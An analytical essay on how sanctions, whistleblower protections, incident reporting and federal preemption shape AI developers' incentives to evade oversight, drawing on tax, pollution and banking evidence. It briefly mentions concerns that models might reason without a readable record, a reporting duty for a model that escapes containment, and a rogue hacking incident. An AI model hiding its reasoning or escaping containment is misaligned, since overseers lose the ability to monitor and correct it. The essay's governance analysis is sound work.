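California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who disclose information with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also give monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous internal reporting channel.

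The act protects employees who report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who takes a concern to an embedded evaluator may have to rely on the company's own rules about what staff can share.

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger, and give them six years to bring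 a claim. The bill offers no reward, so it would make reporting less risky without adding the incentive that seemed to matter in health care.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has issued an alert encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, Mondaq reports. Her office can already act on some of these complaints under data security and computer crime laws, and from January 2027 it will also be able to use the RAISE Act. A confidential channel may encourage reporting more than a right to sue for retaliation does, because an employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify. Confidentiality offers less protection when only a few people knew what was reported.

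### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers who had worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies, the company added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

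*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press.

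The researchers say they received different explanations and nothing in writing about what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and that he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible to humans, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the reason she heard was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of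 Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access itself.

Wiblin thinks the varying explanations make the stated reasons look like pretexts. That is possible, but a company may also have sound reasons to keep the details of a leak investigation private, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. The information at issue was also unclear when OpenAI dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the three broke a legitimate rule, lost their jobs for their views, or both.

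Uncertainty about which conduct led to the dismissals can discourage disclosure. Staff may avoid anything that might resemble that conduct, including conversations their employer would have allowed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, though he has a stake in the matter and nobody has measured the effect. He has asked developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect trade secrets as well as employees. At Anthropic, staff are supposed to share information with METR except in listed categories.

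One of those categories is model architecture, which the three researchers say they had been raising concerns about inside OpenAI. They feared that new designs would let models reason without leaving a record that humans could read. If a developer adopted such a design, an evaluator working under Anthropic's terms might see that the model's reasoning had become harder to follow, but would have no right to examine why. The employees who built it would know, but the company's rules would bar them from telling the evaluator. They could go to California's attorney general, but SB 53 would protect them only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the design posed a specific and substantial danger or that the company had broken the act. A design that only makes future dangers harder to notice might not qualify.

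## Sanctions: whether a reported violation is punished

When an auditor or employee reports a violation, the company loses nothing until somebody imposes a sanction. The fourth premise is that this sanction exceeds the gain from the evasion. To deter evasion, the sanction must exceed that gain even after it is multiplied by the chance of detection and the chance that detection leads to a sanction.

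*Follow-through* is the chance that a detected violation leads to a sanction, which depends on both reporting and punishment. Suppose the fine is $1 million, overseers detect 90 per cent of violations, and 15 per cent of detected violations end in a fine. The expected fine is 0.9 × 0.15 × $1 million, or $135,000. Another layer of oversight that raises detection to 97 per cent adds about $10,000. Raising follow-through to 50 per cent instead brings the expected fine to $450,000. From the original rates, an extra percentage point of follow-through adds $9,000, while an extra percentage point of detection adds $1,500.

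Better detection and more reliable punishment do little to deter concealment if the maximum fine is far below the gain. If an honest report would delay a model's release and cost the developer $50 million, a $1 million fine cannot deter concealment even when detection and punishment are certain. If 90 per cent of violations are detected and 15 per cent of those are punished, the fine would have to exceed $370 million. Gary Becker pointed out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a government can make up for rare punishment with heavier fines, but it can do so only up to what the law allows and the offender can pay.

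### How large the fines are

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to the text in AGORA, the penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or file a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

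Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, which could cost far more than the fine.

The largest developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The table compares the fines with a hypothetical developer's annual revenue of $50 billion.

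| Instrument | Largest fine | Equivalent in revenue | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes | No known fine |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 to 32 minutes | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | 11 days | No known fine; the power to fine dates from August 2026 |
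| White House accord | None | None | Voluntary |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect only in 2027, so its sanctions are untested. For the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, a hundred times the share it would be for the invented company.

So far, states have relied on older and more general laws. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that eight other states sued the company in October under their consumer protection laws, seeking financial penalties and changes to its safety practices. These cases mostly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users,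 but Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation either. A court that counted every misleading document separately could impose much more than $1 million, though matching a gain of $50 million would take 50 violations at the maximum rate.

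Customers and investors can also punish a company. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), estimated that US companies caught misreporting their accounts lost 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that after environmental violations, companies' share value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation added almost nothing.

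The difference probably arises because false accounts cheat the investors who decide whether to fund the company again, while pollution mainly harms people who do no business with the company. Hiding a catastrophic risk is more like polluting. An AI developer's customers may leave if its model gives them bad answers, but they have less reason to leave over a danger that falls mostly on strangers. Legal sanctions will therefore probably have to provide most of the deterrence for catastrophic risks.

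### When it pays to report an incident

Incident reporting requires a company to give the authorities evidence that may be used against it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, someone who has broken a rule can either confess and pay a fine or keep quiet and risk a larger one.

Suppose the authorities catch 20 per cent of violators who keep quiet and fine each of them $5 million, so that keeping quiet costs $1 million on average. If confessing also costs $5 million, nobody confesses. If it costs slightly less than $1 million, everyone who weighs only expected costs confesses. The rule deters violations as well as before, because a violator still expects to pay about $1 million. The authorities save money because they no longer search for people who have confessed, and violators who dislike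 risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

The fine for a violation that someone confesses has to stay close to the expected cost of keeping quiet about it, because a much lower fine would encourage more people to break the rule and a higher one would encourage them to hide it.

SB 53 imposes no fine for having an incident, but reporting one can still lead to an investigation, lawsuits, delays and new restrictions. Call the total cost of these consequences *R*. If the company hides the incident, it comes to light with probability *p*, and the company then bears the same consequences plus a fine *S* for not reporting. Reporting pays if

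*R* ≤ *p* × (*R* + *S*), which is the same as *R* ≤ *p* × *S* / (1 − *p*).

With *S* at SB 53's maximum of $1 million, the results are:

| Chance that a hidden incident comes to light | Largest cost of disclosure at which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11 million |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 90% | $9 million |
| 95% | $19 million |

If disclosure would cost $50 million, the chance of discovery has to be at least 98 per cent to make reporting worthwhile. A company would therefore report minor incidents and serious ones that are bound to become public, but would have reason to hide a serious incident that only a few of its staff know about. The state most needs a reporting rule for these hidden incidents. The calculation assumes that concealment does not make the other consequences worse. It often does, because customers and judges tend to treat a company that hid an incident more harshly,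 which has the same effect as a larger *S*.

A government can encourage reporting by increasing the fine for silence or by making disclosure less risky. The US takes the second approach in aviation. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

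California's public records exemption also covers incident reports, which makes reporting less damaging to the developer, though officials may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not reduce the penalty for a developer whose incident report reveals that it broke its own safety framework. Such a reduction would follow Kaplow and Shavell's advice, provided the remaining penalty still matched the penalty the developer would expect if it kept quiet.

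### Who guards the guardians

These calculations treat follow-through as a fixed number, but it depends on officials who have their own reasons to act or not. Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of the economic theory of rule design, addressed this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* People can break rules, though economists who design them often assume they won't, and whoever is supposed to punish violations can neglect the job or take a bribe. A second guard could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second, and so on without end. Hurwicz suggested that the chain can end with people who enforce the rules out of a sense of duty.

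The chain could also form a circle. Suppose following up a report would cost a regulator $200,000 in staff time, and it would lose $1 million of its budget if someone exposed its failure to do so. It will follow up if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. That chance depends on a government auditor, who will check the regulator only if the legislature might notice a failure to check. Legislators may worry that the regulator will publish findings that show they ignored a danger.

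Each of the three has a reason to act if it expects the others to act. If all three expect the others to do nothing, the chance of exposure is zero and none of them acts. Either expectation comes true if all three share it, so the same laws and budgets can produce strict enforcement or none. Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that law in general works this way, because a new statute changes behaviour only by changing what people, including police and judges, expect each other to do.

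Such a circle can sustain itself only if each overseer can see when the next one fails to act. SB 53 makes this difficult. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an annual summary, but only of the incidents and employees' reports they have reviewed. The attorney general would not have to include an employee's report that was never opened. The act also does not require officials to publish what they did about the reports they read.

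Someone must also be able to penalize an overseer who does nothing. Only California's attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, so if the attorney general ignores a violation, no other official can pursue them. Voters can remove the attorney general, but only at an election and only if they know what happened. Some US laws avoid relying on a single official by letting private citizens sue. For example, the False Claims Act lets a person with evidence of fraud against the federal government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

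The circle also fails if all its members benefit from leniency. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The governor, the legislature and the attorney general all have a reason not to drive these companies away. This shared incentive did not stop the state from suing OpenAI, but it could weaken enforcement by all three at once, much as relying on company-supplied data can weaken several methods of detection at once.

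### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City requires independent audits of hiring algorithms but has enforced the requirement weakly. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer who ignored the law for a year could owe more than half a million dollars.

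In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and the required notices from 13.

Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may use no tool, may use one it considers exempt, or may be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". A developer that decides whether its own model has reached a risk threshold can leave outsiders with the same uncertainty, as OpenAI did in its dispute with the Midas Project over long-range autonomy.

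Employers also face the self-reporting problem. An audit that shows a tool favours men over women could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination lawsuit. Publishing the audit could cost the employer much more than the fine for not publishing it, especially if the city rarely imposes fines.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the calls that state auditors made to ask about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

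Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law because candidates may not know that software has rejected them. An employer who breaks the duty to notify candidates also gives them no reason to complain about a missing audit. The public's right to report AI incidents is limited in the same way, because people can report only the incidents they know about.

If the city detected one in 17 violations and fined 15 per cent of those, the expected fine for a year's non-compliance was less than $5,000, even at the maximum rate. This is only an illustration, since the 17 cases were potential violations and the department never examined most employers. But it shows how a law that allows a fine of half a million dollars can be a weak deterrent. The evidence was on public websites, so the department could have found many more potential violations without a new reporting duty or better technology.

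The audit also shows what oversight of an enforcement agency can achieve. It exposed the department's weak enforcement, but only after more than two years, and the comptroller can recommend changes but cannot fine employers. DIGIT, which will oversee AI developers for New York State, should have an easier job than the city did, because it will know from registration which few companies the law covers.

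### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* shields a company from some liability if it meets a stated requirement. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law Governor Newsom signed sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law. The article does not mention such a defence.

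A safe harbour of this kind makes liability depend on the audit, so the auditor's mistakes become a common cause of failure for both layers. Suppose an auditor misses 30 per cent of dangerous faults, and courts would hold the developer liable for 40 per cent of the faults the auditor misses. Both layers then fail for 18 per cent of dangerous faults (0.3 × 0.6). If certification blocks the lawsuits, the courts cannot hold the developer liable for any fault the auditor misses, and the joint failure rate rises to 30 per cent.

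But a safe harbour may also persuade more companies to hire an auditor. If audits are voluntary and only half of developers would otherwise have one, the other half face only the courts, which in this example fail 60 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is then 39 per cent, and a safe harbour that persuaded every developer to have an audit would reduce it to 30 per cent. Where audits are compulsory, as they will be in Illinois, a safe harbour removes the protection of the courts without adding any audits.

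A narrower shield could keep most of the benefit. It might reduce only punitive damages, or lapse when a company has withheld relevant information from its auditor. The second condition matters most for evasion, because a company that obtained its certificate by deception would lose the protection.

In US law on medical products, whether federal approval protects a company from lawsuits can depend on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's lawsuit after the device burst during surgery. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a jury's award against a drug maker stand, although the same federal agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices, but not for drugs.

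SB 53 contains its own limited safe harbour. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with California's reporting duty, even if the rule does not require any report to California. A developer that fails to follow it would still violate SB 53, so the state sanction would still apply. But state officials might no longer receive the reports they need to notice the violation.

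### When federal law overrides state law

The US Congress can remove layers of oversight through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. It also cancels any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

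A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override some state laws for three years. It would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The draft might override SB 53's requirement that developers assess the risks of models they use only internally, depending on how courts distinguished development from use. It also adopts many safety provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but with a different penalty structure, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

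One commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The federal government can also challenge state laws in court by arguing that they burden trade between states. According to another commentary from the institute, the main state laws on frontier AI will probably survive such challenges, so Congress is the greater threat to them.

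### Anthropic's draft bill

The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. Politico had obtained the text. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the findings.

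In exchange, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Wiblin says this would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York.

The draft would also let the federal government stop a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent danger of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ask a single federal court in Washington, explain specifically how and when the catastrophe could happen, and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the department. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its case again to renew it. No other federal agency could halt a model independently, though Wiblin notes that the White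 House would keep existing tools such as export controls.

The draft bill is ambiguous about whether states could still halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It lists the power to do so "by statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action" among those that states would apparently lose. But this clause is not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep the power. Wiblin finds it hard to explain why the clause is there unless the drafters meant to take that power away from states.

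Many AI safety advocates objected to the draft bill, and thezvi collected their responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does, because it combined broad preemption with an "absurdly high bar" for federal action. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic's June policy framework had opposed preemption unless a federal law at least matched the framework's strongest measures. He thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

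Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers had. He thought its provisions on auditors' continuous employment and access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. But he found the draft weaker than that bill on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, and criticised it for not requiring auditors to have a government licence, which he considers the minimum protection against competition that rewards lenient audits.

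*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He described the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals and said it was shared with a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept the role of state common law on liability. He said the company would revise the text to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

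Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to halt models quickly in an emergency but also wanted to guard against abuse of that power. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it. He added that the draft already went further than before, because it would allow a court to stop internal use of a dangerous model and would require a report when a model escapes containment and gains access to outside systems. thezvi accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement.

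Cimino defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion on the grounds that it came from California's SB 53, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider it. SB 53 uses the threshold to help define the risks that a company has to assess and disclose, whereas the draft uses it to limit when the government may stop a model. The draft also requires the danger to be imminent, which SB 53 does not. A threshold that is reasonable for disclosure rules may be much too high for an emergency order, particularly if the danger is irreversible. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the next year would clearly qualify.

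The promise to keep state liability law addresses only part of the criticism. Cimino cited federal rules on nuclear safety and medical devices as precedents for preemption, and the two treat lawsuits differently. The device rules blocked the patient's claim in *Riegel*, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though safety regulation was a federal matter. The draft follows the nuclear model on this point, and Anthropic (2026) had written in June that compliance with a federal regime should not itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". Lawsuits for damages can therefore still deter a developer that expects to survive and pay, but they cannot replace an order that stops a catastrophe before it happens.

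Anthropic has reasons to fear a government that can halt models easily. The Trump administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times. Bullock and Wiblin accept that an administration hostile to one developer could abuse broad emergency powers. Giving more authorities the power to halt models would also lead to more mistaken orders. If ten states each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly halting a model, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 40 per cent.

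By the same arithmetic, relying on one department and one court is dangerous. If the Commerce Department would act in 60 per cent of real emergencies, the other 40 per cent would go unchecked, and a secretary who was slow or friendly to a developer could make that share much larger. When the potential harm is catastrophic, failing to act is the worse error, because a developer can recover from a mistaken halt of a few weeks, even though it may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while nobody can undo a catastrophe. This favours a second route to the court, with a quick hearing at which the developer can challenge the order.

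For anyone who still wants federal preemption, Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same Washington court as the Secretary of Commerce. Developers would still face one legal standard and one court, which largely avoids the problem of ten states issuing separate orders. A hostile or inactive federal administration could no longer decide alone whether a court heard the evidence. However, attorneys general would still have to meet the high burden of proof, and the evidence they needed would be harder to get if the same bill had ended their states' right to incident reports.

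## Displacement: evasion that moves to what no layer checks

A fine that outweighs the gain from one evasion deters only that evasion. The company may be able to get the same gain in a way that nobody checks. *Displacement* is this shift of evasion from conduct that overseers check to conduct that they don't. The fifth premise is that the company has no cheaper form of evasion that every layer would miss.

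A company can shift its evasion from one item to another, by correcting one figure in a report and distorting a different one. It can shift its evasion in time, by complying only on the days when somebody measures. It can also move an activity to a place, scale or use that the rule does not cover. Economists have measured such shifts in tax, pollution control and banking, but there is little direct evidence about AI so far.

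### Tax notices in Ecuador

Denmark's cross-checks work well on wages because the employer reports the whole amount. Company profit is harder to check because it is revenue minus costs, and outsiders usually see only part of each. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to cross-check revenue on a large scale.

For each firm, the authority combined the total purchases that other companies reported making from it with records of its card sales, exports and bank interest. This gave a minimum for the firm's revenue, since it left out most cash sales to the public. About 24 per cent of company tax returns declared less than this minimum. In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices about such discrepancies and asked the firms to file amended returns. The notices concerned past years, so the firms' actual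 business activity was already fixed and only their reporting could change.

Most firms did nothing, and only 11 to 19 per cent filed an amended return, depending on the year. Some notices never arrived, but the authority also had little power to make firms respond. The law let it prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered the notice in person, which was too expensive to do thousands of times.

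The firms that did correct their revenue disclosed little beyond what the authority already knew. When the notice gave the authority's figure, they raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of the amended returns matched the figure exactly. When the notice mentioned a discrepancy but not its size, they added only 36 cents per dollar. In both cases they also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for each added dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit rose by only about 4 cents per added dollar.

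Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that honest mistakes explain most of the pattern, although some firms may have been correcting such mistakes. More than a quarter of the firms that received notices had originally declared no revenue, and over half the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the forgotten part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Firms also tended to add costs that are hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". The researchers conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake, but they cannot say how many because some firms may also have left genuine costs off their first returns.

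A firm might leave out genuine costs because auditors look at its profit rate. In the researchers' model, a profit of $100 on revenue of $1,000 looks plausible, while the same profit on revenue of $1 million invites an audit. A firm that wants to declare a small profit therefore does best to underreport both revenue and costs. The notice makes it risky to declare less revenue than the authority can prove, so the firm raises its declared revenue to that figure and no further. It then raises its declared costs, which reduces its tax but also its profit rate, until the extra risk of an audit outweighs the saving.

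Suppose a firm declares revenue of $200,000 and costs of $180,000, then receives a notice showing that its revenue was at least $300,000. If it responds like the average firm in the study, it adds $100,000 of revenue and $96,000 of costs. Its profit rises from $20,000 to $24,000, and its profit rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, which may still look normal. The authority cannot easily object to the new costs, because suppliers' reports show only the minimum the firm spent, and only a full audit could show that it spent no more.

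If every firm that received a notice about its 2009 or 2010 return had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, the government would have collected another $193 million. The firms that amended those returns accounted for about $23 million of this, but the notices raised only about $2 million. Most of the shortfall came from firms that ignored the notices, which is a failure of the fourth premise. But even if every firm had responded, and had offset the new revenue as the firms that amended did, the notices would have raised less than a tenth of the $193 million.

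Like taxable profit, a developer's overall risk rating depends on two things, in this case how dangerous a model's abilities are and how well the safeguards contain them. An outside evaluator's results may force a developer to admit that a model is more capable than it had reported. If nobody can test the developer's claims about its safeguards, it could then make a stronger claim about them and leave the overall rating unchanged. This is a prediction from the tax evidence, and no public evidence shows a developer doing it.

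### Measured and unmeasured work

Displacement does not require dishonesty. Teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may teach the tested skills more and everything else less. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this example to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work accurately.

In a simple case of their model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. An extra hour on the measured task is worth *B*₁ to the employer, and an hour on the unmeasured one is worth *B*₂. Each extra hour on the measured task takes *k* hours away from the other. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

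*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

Suppose an hour of measured work is worth $100 and an hour of unmeasured work $150. If the tasks don't compete for time, *k* is zero and the employer should pay the full $100. If each measured hour displaces half an hour of the other task, the best reward falls to $25. If it displaces 40 minutes, the best reward is zero, and any bonus for the measured task does more harm than good. The employer has to know about the unmeasured task to set the right reward, even though the bonus does not apply to it.

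Safety staff at an AI company also have limited time. If the state fines a developer for a late incident report but never for failing to look for unfamiliar dangers, managers may move people from searching to reporting. The law would then improve the company's documents but possibly reduce safety. Nobody has measured whether this has happened since SB 53 took effect.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not imply that regulators should stop fining companies for what they can measure. A fixed wage works in the model because it assumes that workers enjoy their job up to a point, and so put in some effort without a bonus. A company that would do no safety work voluntarily has no unmeasured effort for fines to divert. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could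 likewise keep its compliance staff separate from the researchers who look for new dangers. It would need more people, and it could still save money by understaffing the research team.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has allowed many of its monitoring sites to sample the air for fine particles only once every six days, to save money. It publishes the dates a year in advance. Counties that exceed the national limits face stricter permits for factories and can lose federal money for roads, so polluters and local officials have reason to care about those dates.

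Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on the unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual standard, and was close to zero when it had been well below it.

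Sites with daily monitoring had no such gap. The gap also disappeared at sites on the six-day schedule after the EPA closed them, although the schedule continued elsewhere. Few other explanations fit a pattern that repeats every six days and ends when monitoring stops.

Local governments seem to have contributed. Many of them issue warnings on days of bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a warning was about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day, which amounts to roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. Local governments, the overseers closest to the polluters, thus shared the polluters' interest in a good reading. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product factories, which often run well below capacity and can postpone work more easily than coal power plants, which run around the clock.

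Polluters apparently cut back on monitoring days without polluting more on the other five. When a monitor closed, the air got worse on the former monitoring days and changed little on the rest. The known schedule therefore did no visible harm compared with having no monitor, but it made the official readings too favourable, especially in the counties closest to breaking the limit.

An operator can also influence monitoring results by not taking a reading. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

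### Banks at the end of the year

Banks shrink parts of their business just before regulators measure them, a practice known as *window-dressing*. International rules require the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world's financial system to hold extra capital. Regulators score each bank on 13 indicators of its size and connections, mostly using figures for the last day of its financial year, and sort the banks into bands. Moving up a band raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5 and 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, so a bank just above the edge of a band can lower its requirement a lot by shrinking slightly.

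Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used this to separate the effect of the rule from the usual year-end slowdown, with data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. Before the rule took effect in 2016, banks near the edge of a band behaved much like the others. Afterwards, they cut their derivatives contracts at year-end significantly more than the others did. The researchers attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts to the rule. That is about €30 trillion in face value, or 5 per cent of the world total, though the money at risk is far smaller.

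Banks can also cut back on *repos*, which are short-term secured loans between financial institutions. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found year-end falls in repos at 23 large banks, sometimes by more than 20 per cent of the third-quarter amount. Naylor and colleagues found signs that the capital rule contributed to these falls, but the result was statistically weaker and they drew no firm conclusion. They also cite an estimate that window-dressing lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them escaped the extra requirement altogether.

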